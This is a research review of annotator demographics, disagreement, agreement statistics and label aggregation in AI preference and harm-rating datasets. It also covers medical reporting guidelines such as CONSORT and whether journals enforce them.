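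Average differences are usually smaller than in that example. In *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, Pei and Jurgens (2023) asked 262 people, from a sample matched to the US population by sex, age and race, to rate 50 Reddit comments each for offensiveness from 1 to 5. They adjusted for the comment and other attributes. Compared with Asian annotators, Black annotators gave ratings 0.18 points higher and Hispanic annotators gave ratings 0.41 points lower. People aged 60 to 64 gave ratings 0.31 points higher than the youngest group. Men's and women's ratings did not differ detectably.

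The analysis treats one person's 50 ratings as if they came from 50 people, which makes the results look more certain than they are. If stable differences between individuals caused a tenth of the remaining variation, the margins of error for these group differences would be about 2.4 times as wide. The gap between Black and Asian annotators could then be due to chance, and the gap between Hispanic and Asian annotators would barely remain significant.

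### Evidence that demographics explain little

For *PluriHarms* (2026), Li, Mire and colleagues had 100 people on Prolific rate the harmfulness of the same 150 prompts from 0 to 100. Demographic and psychological traits explained 2.3% of the variance in the ratings, or 6.9% when the analysis included combinations of traits. Features of the prompts, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27%. The traits most strongly associated with higher ratings were experiencing toxic behaviour online and using social media frequently. Race and income were not significant predictors by themselves. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) cites an analysis of eight other datasets in which attributes such as age, gender and income also explained only a limited part of the variation between annotators.

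A stricter test is whether demographics help predict a new annotator's judgments. Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, trained a language model on 147,297 labels from 2,614 annotators, covering offensiveness, politeness, safety, sentiment and intimacy. When the test included the same annotators as the training data, adding each annotator's age, gender, race and education to the input improved the model's predictions a little. Adding an annotator identifier improved them much more. For annotators who were not in the training data, the demographic information made almost no difference.

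The researchers then found that the annotators who had benefited in the first test were mostly people whose combination of attributes nobody else shared. The model had apparently used combinations such as "Hispanic woman, 40 to 44, college degree" to identify individual annotators, and had learned little about Hispanic women or college graduates in general. All the annotators were from the United States, so the study can't rule out larger differences between countries.

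Zhang and Çöltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, argue that earlier work used too few attributes. With seven or eight, including political ideology and sexuality, their model's F1 score (a measure of accuracy on which 1 is perfect) was 0.73 for hate speech and 0.65 for toxicity, compared with 0.61 and 0.54 for the best model without demographics. However, they split the training and test data by text, not by annotator, and the published counts imply that nearly all the hate speech annotators in the test data were also in the training data. With that many attributes, many annotators must have had a unique combination, so the model could have recognised individuals here too. Testing it on new annotators would show whether its advantage depends on this.

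### How both can be true

In an evenly split population, the invented groups X and Y differ by 30 percentage points in how often they prefer A, yet group membership explains only 9% of the variance in individual choices. Someone who knows an annotator's group can guess that person's choice correctly 65% of the time, compared with 55% by always guessing A. If the groups preferred A 55% and 45% of the time, membership would explain just 1% of the variance. Changing the sample from 80% X to 20% X would still reverse the majority preference, with the share choosing A falling from 53% to 47%.

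Averaging over many people largely cancels out their personal differences, but collecting more labels does not correct an error in a group's share of the sample.

Differences between groups can also be concentrated in borderline cases. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a White annotator, even though differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variance. If a White annotator has a 10% chance of calling a tweet sexist, this odds ratio implies a 38% chance for a Black annotator. If the White annotator's chance is 99%, the Black annotator's is 99.8%. A dataset full of clear-cut items will therefore show little effect of demographics. Choosing between two good responses to the same prompt is often a close call, so preference data may be more sensitive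 to who is judging.

### A test on preference data

Most of these studies concern offensive or harmful text. The most direct recent test on preferences between chatbot responses comes from Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, who invited PRISM's participants back in 2025. The 530 who returned, from 52 countries, each talked to four models without knowing which was which:

| Model | Share of first choices | Average rating compared with the ordinary model (0–100 scale) |
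|---|---|---|
| Trained on PRISM and adapted to the participant's own past ratings | 31.8% | +5.8 |
| Trained on all PRISM participants' ratings together | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Ordinary Llama model | 22.0% | – |
| Llama model with a description of the participant in its instructions | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The descriptions contained either demographics alone, such as age, gender and employment, or demographics plus a summary of the participant's stated preferences and past conversations. Participants gave models with only demographics an average rating of 52, and those also given the summary 59. Models given a description of the user were less popular than models given none, partly because they wrote shorter answers. After adjustment for length, they were no longer significantly less likely to be a participant's first choice.

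The experiment suggests that age, gender and employment are poor predictors of what an individual wants from a chatbot, or at least that these Llama models could not use them. It did not test whether groups differ on average. It also did not include a model trained on ratings from a narrower group of people, so it can't show how much PRISM's diversity helped the model trained on everyone's ratings. The case for reporting demographics with preference data therefore rests on average differences between groups, and there is less evidence about the size of those differences for everyday preferences than for judgments of offensiveness.

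### When attributes identify people

Linked attributes are the most useful demographic information for readers and the riskiest for annotators, because a combination of attributes can identify a person. Suppose a project has 40 annotators and records five age bands, three gender categories and four countries, which makes 60 possible combinations. If the annotators were spread across them at random, about 21 would be the only person in their combination. In practice, people cluster in the common combinations, and those who are alone in theirs tend to belong to minorities. Homan and colleagues' data include only one nonbinary annotator among 252, so gender alone would single that person out.

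A former colleague who knows that a Kenyan woman in her fifties worked on the project could find her identifier even if her name were removed, and then see every judgment she made, perhaps including some about religion or abortion. The model in *Beyond Demographics* picked out individuals using only four attributes.

Coarser categories reduce the risk. With two age bands, four countries and no gender, the 40 annotators would fall into eight combinations averaging five people each, and probably nobody would be the only person in theirs. A project can also set a minimum, such as ten people, for any combination it publishes. But broad categories can hide differences. A single "Asian" category would have obscured the distinct patterns that Homan and colleagues found among South Asian and East Asian women.

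**Publishing only a group summary** is safer but rules out reweighting. A good compromise is to publish the main results for each group as well. In the first example, a reader who knows the two rates, 70% and 40%, and the number of annotators behind each can estimate the result for any mix of X and Y without seeing individual records. This works only for published comparisons. Very small groups should be left out, because if all three members of a group voted the same way, the group's total reveals each vote.

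**Controlled access** means researchers apply for the detailed records and promise not to identify anyone. It suits large datasets with sensitive attributes, but someone has to handle the applications, possibly for years, and the promises are hard to enforce. PRISM is public, but its terms forbid identifying participants. Kirk and colleagues also checked the conversations for personal information, but acknowledge that some risk remains because people discussed sensitive subjects.

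Letting annotators decline demographic questions respects their wishes but leaves gaps in the data. Pei and Jurgens explained why they were asking and let people decline, and over 95% of the offensiveness annotators completed the questionnaire. In Homan and colleagues' data, 44 of the 252 annotators did not give their race or ethnicity. People who decline may judge differently from those who answer, and later users of the data may drop their labels, as *Which Demographics do LLMs Default to During Annotation?* (2024) did when it reused Pei and Jurgens's data. A project should keep these annotators' labels, record the missing demographics as "not stated", and report how many such labels there are. It should also tell annotators that declining will not affect their pay.

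### When to ask for demographics

Authors should have to report demographics if they claim that their data represent a population or if they compare groups, since readers can't otherwise check the claim. They should also have to provide a group summary when annotators judge offensiveness, safety, politics or other social questions and the authors want to generalise beyond the people they recruited. If the groups are large enough, authors should add results by group or linked attributes. As Xu and colleagues advise, a project should define its target population before recruiting, so it can set quotas for groups that would otherwise be too small.

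For subjective and social tasks, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) recommends reporting relevant characteristics such as age, gender, country of residence, country of origin and political orientation. Five age bands, three gender categories, four countries for each country question and three political categories would produce 720 combinations, so a small project should publish totals for each attribute separately.

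Aroyo and colleagues describe demographics as stand-ins for social experiences that are hard to measure directly. If a project can ask about the experience itself, such as how often someone has faced abuse online, the answer may be more informative than age or race.

For most tasks with a correct answer, such as checking code or translations, language and country are enough demographic detail if the paper also reports the annotators' relevant skills. Pei and Jurgens found that accuracy on a reading comprehension task varied with education, age and race, but a short test measures reading ability more directly and less intrusively than questions about these traits. Papers should report how fluent the annotators are in the language and which country they live in, adding their country of origin if it matters to the task.

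Some projects should not collect demographics. Kunilovskaya and colleagues warn against pressing authors to gather sensitive information when it is unnecessary, unsafe or ethically inappropriate. In a country that prosecutes gay people, for example, recording annotators' sexuality could endanger them. Authors who collect no demographics should explain why and limit their claims to match. A paper might say, "We did not collect demographic data because our 12 annotators could be identified from it. All of them live in Kenya and are fluent in English and Swahili. We do not claim that their preferences represent those of other Kenyans."

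## Measuring and handling disagreement

Annotators who work under the same instructions for the same pay still disagree. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) looked at two datasets in which several people had judged each pair of chatbot responses. Annotators had opposing preferences on 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2, an earlier NVIDIA dataset. These figures leave out pairs where every preference was slight.

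### Why annotators disagree

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other takes 53 words to explain that it depends on the person. Suppose five people judge this pair, and three prefer the short response. The other two could have ended up in the minority for several reasons:

| Source of disagreement | What may have happened | Evidence that would help to identify it |
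|---|---|---|
| A slip | An annotator misread a response or clicked the wrong button | A different answer when the pair comes up again; a very short completion time |
| Unclear instructions | Nobody told the annotators whether length matters | Questions to the researchers; higher agreement after a revision |
| Different readings of a criterion | Some take "helpful" to mean thorough, others to mean quick to use | Written reasons; interviews |
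| Different values or tastes | Everyone reads "helpful" the same way, but some people like more detail | The same choice on repeats and on similar pairs |
| No settled preference | An annotator sees little difference and picks one | Different answers on repeats; use of a "no preference" option |

When annotators split three to two between two responses, the labels alone seldom reveal whether the cause was a slip, unclear instructions or a difference in taste. A project should correct slips and rewrite unclear instructions, but it should keep disagreements that reflect differences in taste, because they are a finding about people.

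Zhang and colleagues tried to identify the causes of disagreement by reading contested pairs and sorting them into ten categories. A pair could have several causes. Length was the most common, contributing to 38% of the disagreements in MultiPref and 44% in HelpSteer2. Formatting contributed to 20% and 32%, respectively, and ambiguous prompts to about a fifth in each dataset. They concluded that most disagreements come from individual preferences, not from annotators' errors.

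That conclusion is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the texts and did not ask the annotators. None of the ten categories covers careless clicks, since the error category covers mistakes in the responses. If an annotator had clicked the wrong button on the necklace pair, the researchers would probably have attributed the disagreement to length.

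### What an agreement coefficient measures

The simplest measure is raw agreement, the share of items to which annotators give the same label. It can be high merely because one label is very common. Krippendorff's alpha, a widely used agreement coefficient, corrects for this:

α = 1 − D_o / D_e

D_o is the observed disagreement, and D_e is the disagreement expected if the same labels were assigned to the items at random. Alpha is 1 when annotators always agree, 0 when they agree as much as chance would produce, and negative when they agree less than that. For rating scales, alpha can also weight a four-point gap more heavily than a one-point gap.

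Suppose two annotators mark ten responses as harmful or harmless and agree on eight. Raw agreement is 80%, so observed disagreement (D_o) is 0.2. If their 20 labels consist of 10 "harmful" and 10 "harmless", two labels drawn at random will differ 52.6% of the time (2 × 10 × 10 / (20 × 19)), and alpha is 1 − 0.2/0.526, or about 0.62. If the labels are instead 18 "harmless" and 2 "harmful", two random labels will differ only 18.9% of the time, and alpha is about −0.06.

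In the lopsided case, there were only two "harmful" labels, and each went to a response that the other annotator called harmless. The negative alpha correctly indicates that these labels cannot reliably identify harmful responses. It does not show that the annotators were careless, because there were hardly any harmful responses for them to agree on.

*Developments in the field of reliability and agreement studies*, a plan for a review of methods in health, psychology and education, defines agreement as the degree to which ratings are identical and reliability as the ability to tell people or objects apart. Raw agreement measures the first, and alpha is closer to the second.

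The problem also occurs in real data. For *PairPref* (2026), a benchmark of when a chatbot should apply a user's remembered preferences, two annotators agreed on 99.25% of 400 judgments about whether a preference applied and on 99.5% of 200 comparisons of paired situations. Cohen's kappa, a similar coefficient for two annotators, was 0.985 for the first task and 0.000 for the second. In the second task, one annotator must have given all 200 pairs the same label while the other made one exception, which is enough to make kappa zero. On another question, the annotators agreed every time but used only one label, which leaves kappa undefined.

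Coefficients from small samples are also unstable. With roughly balanced labels, one more disagreement among the ten responses would lower alpha from 0.62 to about 0.42. Deleting the two contested responses before calculating alpha would raise it to 1. NVIDIA's coefficient of 0.89 for HelpSteer3-Preference partly reflects such a deletion.

A reader therefore needs to know how often annotators used each label, how many annotators there were, how many items more than one of them judged, and what the project removed before calculating agreement. The number of items judged more than once is easy to overlook, but a dataset of 100,000 comparisons might have an agreement coefficient based on 200 of them, perhaps from a training round in which annotators were unusually careful.

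Medicine has a reporting guideline for such figures, the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS). It dates from 2011 and has 15 items. *Handheld Dynamometer for Hamstring Strength Test Using Two Different Hand Placements/Methods*, a study of a muscle test, reproduces the checklist. Researchers must state:

- how they chose the sample, and how many raters, subjects and repeat observations it included;
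- the raters' training and experience;
- the time between repeated measurements, and what the raters knew when they made them;
- whether the raters worked independently;
- the statistical methods, and the uncertainty of the results.

Nearly all of these items apply directly to preference data, but none explicitly covers the distribution of labels, which a dataset paper should also report. *Experience Applying the Guidelines for Reporting Reliability and Agreement Studies (GRRAS)* warns that agreement studies are often a small part of a larger project, whose design may leave them with too little data. It advises deciding before any data is collected whether to compare raters with one another or with themselves.

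### Whether annotators agree with themselves

Projects usually measure how consistent annotators are with themselves by showing them some items again after a delay. *Aligning Intraobserver Agreement by Transitivity* (2020) notes that repeating items takes time and money, and that tired or distracted people may do worse the second time for reasons unrelated to the task. When annotators make comparisons, a project can instead check whether someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.

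Annotators can disagree with each other even when each one rates consistently. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated how similar two AI responses were on a five-point scale. Agreement between annotators (alpha) was 0.61 for similarity of form and 0.33 for similarity of meaning. When annotators saw a pair again much later, with the responses in reverse order, every new rating was within a point of the old one. Random clicking would not produce that pattern, so the annotators more likely had different ideas of what counts as similar meaning. However, "within a point" is a lenient test of consistency on such a short scale.

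Preferences between responses seem to be less stable. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, ten participants judged 75 pairs again after three days, without seeing their earlier answers. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% when they had first called a response "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better". With so few comparisons, the gap between these figures could be due to chance.

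The 68% figure fits very different explanations, so it doesn't show that many of these people had no real preference. Leaving ties aside, if everyone has a preference on every pair and acts on it 80% of the time, they will repeat their choice 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). They will also do so if they have firm preferences on 36% of the pairs and guess on the rest (0.36 + 0.64 × 0.5). Showing each pair four times would barely help tell these cases apart, because people would give the same answer all four times on 41% of pairs in the first case and 44% in the second.

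Different questions about the same experience can also produce different answers. In the PRISM-X experiment, Kirk and colleagues had participants rate and rank four models after talking to them. The two methods produced the same favourite 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. But 92.0% of participants agreed that a description of their ideal AI they had written two years earlier still reflected their preferences. This is a weak test, since it is easy to agree with one's own words, but people may have lasting general preferences and be much less predictable about particular responses.

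### Whether inconsistency means no preference

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers worry too much about how to combine preferences and too little about whether the labels record preferences at all. They draw on a 1964 study by Philip Converse, who found that many people's answers to the same political questions changed almost at random over time. They distinguish four types of response:

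- a non-attitude, which someone gives only because the task requires an answer;
- a constructed preference, which someone forms on the spot from whatever is most noticeable;
- a measurement artifact, such as a misunderstood scale or an unread response;
- a genuine preference, which may be firm or still unsettled.

They advise excluding or downweighting non-attitudes, asking better questions where preferences are constructed, fixing the task where it produces artifacts, and training on genuine preferences.

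To find examples, they searched PRISM for cases where the same person scored the same response from the same model to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. Of the 44 cases they found, they classified 25 as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, 4 as artifacts and 1 as a genuine but unsettled preference. In one case, someone gave a chatbot's friendly reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100.

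Ghafouri and colleagues looked only at inconsistent ratings, so, as they acknowledge, these cases cannot show how common non-attitudes are. The classification also depended on whether the researchers could imagine anyone having a preference about the exchange. They could not for greetings and other small talk, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes.

Some of the 44 cases may not be repeats over time. After the first turn of a conversation, PRISM showed participants two responses from the same model side by side, and a model can produce the same text twice. One of the prompts reads, "I disagree. Anyone who leads an insurrection can't be a good person." Few people would type that word for word in two separate conversations. Four of the nine published examples also include a score of exactly 50, the middle of the scale. If the slider started there, some participants may not have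 moved it, and their scores of 50 would be a measurement fault, not evidence about whether they had a preference.

The second test used the 0–100 harm ratings in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues picked out seven pairs of similar prompts and judged three to be equivalent in meaning. On those three, 16.7% of the annotators' paired ratings were more than 30 points apart. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a similar request.

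This is inconsistency only if the prompts are equivalent. The average ratings for the two reactor prompts were 79.6 and 64.7, so the annotators as a group saw a difference. The lower-rated prompt asks how to "maximize reactor power output", which may sound like a more legitimate aim. For an equivalent pair about executives at Goldman Sachs, both averages were 6.2, and only 5% of annotators rated the two prompts more than 30 points apart.

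The paper's best-known result is that removing inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. This result relies on a special definition of "inconsistent". For each annotator, the researchers divided the spread of ratings within a theme, such as child harm, by the spread of random selections of that person's ratings. They treated a ratio near 1 as a sign of weak or absent preferences. They then split the annotators into a half with lower ratios and a half with higher ratios, and compared the two using simulated votes by five people at a time.

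This ratio does not measure whether people contradict themselves. An annotator who rates five theft prompts 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 according to how serious they are, and gives five privacy prompts the same spread of ratings for the same reason, has a ratio of about 1.1. Someone who gives every theft prompt 80 and every privacy prompt 20 has a ratio of 0. Both might give exactly the same ratings a year later, and the first is arguably paying more attention. This is a practical concern in PluriHarms because Li and colleagues deliberately varied how harmful the prompts were.

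The size of the effect is also uncertain. The appendix counts 17 prompts whose verdict changed when only the half of annotators with lower ratios voted, which is 11.3% of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms. The 18.6% figure would roughly fit if the analysis covered only about 91 prompts, or if it also counted the 11 prompts whose verdict changed when only the other half voted. Removing any half of the annotators would probably change some verdicts, because Li and colleagues aimed for 64% of the prompts to be near the middle of the harm scale. Comparing this with the effect of removing a random half would show how many changes are due to the ratio.

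The annotators with lower ratios rated prompts about 13 points more harmful on average, so the choice of whom to remove affects the average rating. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that inconsistencies vary with the content and remain among people who pass attention checks, which is a reasonable reply to the objection that inconsistent people are merely inattentive. The paper makes a good case for testing whether labels are stable, but it does not establish how many labels reflect no underlying preference.

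Few preference datasets allow such a test, because they never show an annotator the same item twice. To make one possible, a project would need to:

- repeat 5–8% of each annotator's items, and at least 15 to 20 of them, as Ghafouri and colleagues recommend;
- leave at least 20 other items in between, and preferably wait for another session;
- show exactly the same responses with the same answer options, and hide the earlier answer;
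- mark the repeats in the published data, with the time of each judgment and the position of each response.

In one example, five annotators label 2,000 items each at $0.50 an item. Repeating 5% of the items to check consistency adds $250 to the $5,000 budget. Repeats add proportionally much more work when many people each label only a few items. Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference contributed about 19 published scores each on average, so 20 repeats per person would roughly double the work. Such a project could still repeat one or two items per person to estimate consistency across the whole dataset.

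Even 20 repeated items are a poor basis for excluding an annotator. Someone who is consistent 80% of the time could easily score 65% or 95% by chance. Repeated items also don't reveal when an annotator consistently misreads the criterion.

### From five votes to a training label

After annotators have voted on which response they prefer, a project has to decide how to turn their votes into training labels for the reward model. For example, five annotators might prefer response A by three votes to two on one pair and unanimously on another. Under adjudication, the annotators discuss the pair or an additional annotator decides. A soft label keeps the share of votes for each response, so A would get 0.6 on the first pair and 1.0 on the second.

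| Method | What the reward model sees for the 3–2 pair | What it sees for the 5–0 pair |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | A is better | A is better |
| Adjudication | A is better, or B is better | A is better |
| Deletion of contested pairs | Nothing | A is better |
| Soft label | 60% prefer A | 100% prefer A |

Majority vote gives the two pairs the same label. If the reward model predicts a 90% chance that a person prefers A, the training penalty is 0.11 for both, and training will push the prediction higher. With soft labels, the same prediction on the 3–2 pair has a penalty of 0.98, which falls to its minimum of 0.67 when the model predicts 60%. At that prediction, A's reward is about 0.4 higher than B's. Entering the five votes as five separate training examples has the same effect on average.

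Soft labels based on five votes are imprecise because the sample is small. If the population were evenly split, five randomly chosen people would still be unanimous about one time in 16. A majority vote is no more reliable. If 60% of people prefer A, a majority of five randomly chosen people will choose B about 32% of the time.

Adjudication works well when the adjudicator can find out the answer, for example by running a program. On a matter of taste, it lets the adjudicator's opinion outweigh those of five annotators. In their position paper on disagreement, Xu and colleagues point to courts, which issue a single binding ruling but also publish the dissenting opinions. A dataset can likewise contain both the adjudicated label and the original votes. The original votes are also the right basis for an agreement coefficient, since annotators who have just discussed an item and settled on an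 answer will agree almost perfectly. *PairPref* reports agreement from before adjudication, probably for this reason.

Deleting contested pairs makes people appear to agree more than they do, and can make a model look more accurate. After the retest, *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* developed and tested its reward model using only pairs in which one response was judged "much better", which were 291 of the 673 judgments that favored one response. The reported accuracy of 72.8% applies only to these strong preferences, and accuracy on slight preferences could well be lower.

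The argument for deleting divisive prompts is stronger for benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues examined the 50 WildBench prompts that their model identified as the most divisive. On 21 of them, the disagreement was about whether to comply or refuse. WildBench's AI judge favored compliance every time, so a model with a cautious policy lost points on questions that divide people. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability. Benchmark developers who do this should list the removed prompts, because the remaining ones do not test how a model handles controversial requests.

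### How aggregation affects reward models

Zhang and colleagues also trained two reward models on MultiPref, one on the majority labels and the other on every individual vote. On pairs where annotators agreed, the first gave the preferred response an average chance of 79%, and the second 67%. On pairs that most annotators had called a tie, the figures were 66% and 58%. The model trained on every vote was less confident, but it was about equally accurate at predicting individual votes (64.8%, compared with 66.3% for the majority-label model).

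Neither model distinguished contested pairs from agreed ones better than chance. Given one pair of each kind, the model trained on majority labels had a 0.46 chance of picking out the contested pair, and the model trained on every vote had a 0.44 chance, compared with 0.5 for guessing. Apparently, neither had learned to give two responses similar rewards when people disagree about them.

Results were better with a reward model that predicts both an average reward for each response and how widely people's opinions of it vary. Trained on the individual votes, this model scored 0.62 at identifying contested pairs in MultiPref and 0.58 in HelpSteer2, with no loss of accuracy. Another version, which predicts how many annotators will give a response each rating from 1 to 5, scored 0.65 on HelpSteer2.

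These are modest improvements on guessing, and the experiments did not test whether a chatbot trained with such a reward model would please more people. They do show that individual votes contain information that majority labels lack, and that a developer needs a suitable model to use that information.

### The case for annotator-level data

Annotator-level data record each person's judgments under a pseudonymous identifier. Readers can then aggregate the votes in their own way, which they cannot do if a project publishes only the final result.

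Annotator identifiers show who disagreed, which even soft labels don't. Suppose five people judge 100 pairs and split 3–2 on every one. The soft labels are the same no matter who is in the minority. If the identifiers show that the same two people always are, the team probably contains two groups with different tastes. If everyone is in the minority about 40 times, the disagreement looks more like mistakes or close calls.

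For *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang and colleagues needed the individual labels from MultiPref and HelpSteer2, which had originally included only aggregated labels. They then released the individual labels with the support of the datasets' creators. Similarly, Kirk and colleagues included identifiers in PRISM, which allowed Ghafouri and colleagues to look for people who contradicted themselves.

Xu and colleagues go further and argue that preserving disagreement is valuable for its own sake because it reflects the variety of human values. Ghafouri and colleagues would reply that some of the preserved disagreement is only noise. Both positions support publishing individual judgments, ideally with some repeats, because nobody can separate values from noise in a merged label.

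The most common objection to accounting for disagreement is that it is more expensive, which Xu and colleagues concede. Most of the expense comes from collecting several votes per item, since publishing votes that a project already has costs very little. A budget of 30,000 judgments covers 30,000 pairs with one judge each but only 10,000 with three. As a compromise, a project with the same budget can have one person judge each of 27,000 pairs and five people judge each of another 600. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* describes a dataset in which at least 10 people judged each of more than 2,500 sets of responses. Of all the judgments, 44% came with a written reason, which helps to distinguish differences in taste from different readings of the question.

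Privacy is a weaker objection to publishing annotator identifiers than to publishing demographic details. A random code attached to choices between responses about spreadsheets reveals little. The risk grows when annotators write their own prompts or reasons, or judge sensitive topics, because one recognisable comment can link a person to everything under the same code. A project should create new codes for each dataset, so that nobody can use them to track a person across datasets, and check free text for personal details. If the risk is still too high, it can publish the vote counts for each pair of responses without identifiers.

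For **tasks with a correct answer**, the project should use that answer instead of a soft label. If three of five annotators think a program works but a test shows that it doesn't, a soft label would teach the reward model that the program probably works. The individual votes are still worth keeping because they show which annotators missed the fault and how hard it was to spot. They can also expose mistakes in the answer key, so someone should recheck an official answer when several careful people independently reject it.

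## Medical reporting guidelines and whether researchers follow them

The recommendations so far help readers only if authors follow them. Medical researchers have worked on this problem since the 1990s, mainly by writing reporting guidelines, which list the minimum that an account of a study must contain. The best known is CONSORT (Consolidated Standards of Reporting Trials), which covers trials that assign patients to treatments at random. Researchers have since checked thousands of papers against it and run randomised trials of ways to get authors to follow it.

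### What CONSORT contains

CONSORT first appeared in 1996 and reached its fourth version in 2025. Its checklist, in *CONSORT 2025 statement* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), has 30 items, such as who could take part, how the researchers chose the number of participants and what harms occurred. Its flow diagram shows how many people entered each group, received the treatment and remained in the analysis, with reasons for the losses. A long companion article, *CONSORT 2025 explanation and elaboration* (Hopewell, Chan and colleagues, 2025), goes through the items with published examples of good reporting and explains why readers need the information.

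One item concerns allocation concealment, which means keeping the next assignment secret until a patient has joined the trial. A doctor who knows the next patient will get a placebo might hold back someone who is very ill, and the two groups would then differ from the start. Readers can't detect this from the results, so authors must describe how they concealed the assignments, such as with sealed opaque envelopes or a central telephone service.

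CONSORT covers only how a trial is reported. Hopewell and colleagues write that it "does not specify correct methods to be applied universally". A trial in which everyone knew who was getting the drug can comply by reporting that fact, much as a pollster who ran a poor survey can comply with AAPOR's rules by disclosing how it was done.

The 2025 version of CONSORT took five years to produce. In January 2020, the group behind CONSORT began working with the group behind SPIRIT, the equivalent guideline for trial protocols (plans written before a trial starts). They collected comments on the 2010 version and evidence about bias, and listed possible changes. They then ran a Delphi survey, which seeks agreement among experts over several rounds. Participants rated how far they agreed with including each item and could suggest others. The first round had 317 respondents and the third had 290. Thirty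 invited experts discussed the results online for two days in March 2023, and the executive group worked on the wording the following month. The new items include data sharing, authors' conflicts of interest and the handling of missing data.

The survey's participants included 198 statisticians, methodologists or epidemiologists and 73 trial investigators (some were both). The process shows which items these people wanted on the list. Hopewell and colleagues don't mention any test in which authors tried to apply the draft to a manuscript.

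Other groups have written guidelines for other kinds of research, such as ARRIVE for animal experiments and PRISMA for systematic reviews. The international EQUATOR Network (Enhancing the Quality and Transparency of Health Research) has promoted such guidelines since 2006. According to *GoodReports*, the network's database lists more than 400. The network also runs workshops and publishes advice for authors, peer reviewers and editors, as it describes in *Transparent and accurate reporting increases reliability, utility, and impact of your research*, but it can't make journals enforce the guidelines.

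### From publishing a guideline to checking papers

A guideline can influence a paper at several points:

- its developers publish it, and authors may or may not hear of it;
- a journal endorses it, for example by recommending it in its instructions to authors;
- a journal requires authors to submit a completed checklist;
- someone compares the paper with the guideline and asks for what is missing.

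Many studies count both recommendations and compulsory checklists as "endorsement", which makes it hard to tell which had an effect. *Scoping review on interventions to improve adherence to reporting guidelines* (Blanco, Altman and colleagues, 2019) uses a separate term, "implementation", for what journals do to ensure that authors comply.

*Reporting Quality of Randomized Controlled Trials in Antineutrophil Cytoplasmic Autoantibody–Associated Vasculitis* reviewed 31 drug trials for a group of rare diseases of the blood vessels. Of the 20 journals that published the trials, 15 told authors to follow CONSORT, and 8 asked them to upload its checklist or have it ready. Only three trials mentioned the checklist, but the reporting was still fairly good, with a median of 83% of items covered.

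An overall percentage like this can hide serious gaps. *Reporting quality of randomized controlled trials examining nutritional interventions* reviewed 75 trials in people with mild cognitive impairment and found that 95% stated who was eligible, but only 33% described allocation concealment. That description helps readers judge whether the comparison was fair.

### Journals that endorse CONSORT

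The main evidence on endorsement comes from *Does use of the CONSORT Statement impact the completeness of reporting* (Turner, Shamseer and colleagues, 2012), which gathered 50 evaluations covering 16,604 trials. Of these evaluations, 29 could be used to compare journals that endorsed CONSORT with those that did not. Trials in endorsing journals were better reported on 25 of 27 measures, but the difference was statistically significant (at the 1% level) on only five.

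Authors in endorsing journals described allocation concealment 1.81 times as often as authors in other journals, the largest of these differences. If authors described it in 30% of trials in other journals, they would describe it in about 54% of trials in endorsing journals, with a plausible range of 38% to 78%. Authors in endorsing journals also more often explained how they had chosen the sample size and generated the random sequence. There was no difference in how often authors described the treatments themselves.

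Counting 25 results out of 27 makes the evidence look stronger than it is. The measures overlap (five concern blinding, and one is a total score), and a typical comparison used only six evaluations. More importantly, journals chose whether to endorse CONSORT. Those that did may also have stricter editors or attract more experienced authors, and either could explain better reporting.

The results could also understate the effect CONSORT would have if journals enforced it. Turner and colleagues could not find out whether editors did so, and they describe endorsement as a weak intervention because journals gave authors unclear messages about it. Three of the five researchers disclose that they had led the development of CONSORT, which is a reason to want evidence from other teams and other designs.

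### The Nature journals' checklist

In May 2013, the Nature journals began to require a completed checklist for life science papers. *Did a change in Nature journals' editorial policy for life sciences research* (2019) compared papers submitted before and after the change. The researchers matched each paper with one on a similar topic in another publisher's journal, to account for any general improvement. They began with 448 papers from each source and removed names and dates before assessors scored them.

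The main question was whether papers on animal experiments covered randomisation, blinding, sample size and the exclusion of animals. Before the change, none of 203 papers in the Nature journals covered all the points that applied to them. Afterwards, 31 of 189 (16.4%) did. In the other journals, one of 164 papers did before the change and one of 189 did after.

Authors could satisfy most of these points by admitting that they had not taken a precaution, which accounts for much of the improvement. The share of papers in the Nature journals that reported blinding rose from 4% to 23%. Among the other papers, the share that mentioned blinding at all, for example to say there was none, rose from 2% to 55%. The experiments may not have improved much, but readers could now tell which ones lacked blinding.

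A smaller study had a similar result. *A checklist is associated with increased quality of reporting preclinical biomedical research* (Han, Olonisakin and colleagues, 2017) compared 80 papers from *Nature* and *Cell*. *Nature* had a compulsory checklist, while *Cell* only made similar recommendations. Between 2013 and 2015, reporting of randomisation, blinding and sample size improved at least three times as much in *Nature* as in *Cell*.

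Neither study can separate the effect of the checklist from the effects of anything else *Nature*'s editors did to improve reporting. The studies also differ on when authors had to complete the checklist, which matters to anyone who wants to copy the policy. It was before peer review according to Han and colleagues, who confirmed the procedure with the editors, and at revision according to the larger study.

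### Trials of checklists, reminders and templates

Randomised trials avoid the problem of comparing different journals, but they were still rare in 2019, when a review by Blanco and colleagues found that only four of 90 studies of ways to improve adherence were randomised.

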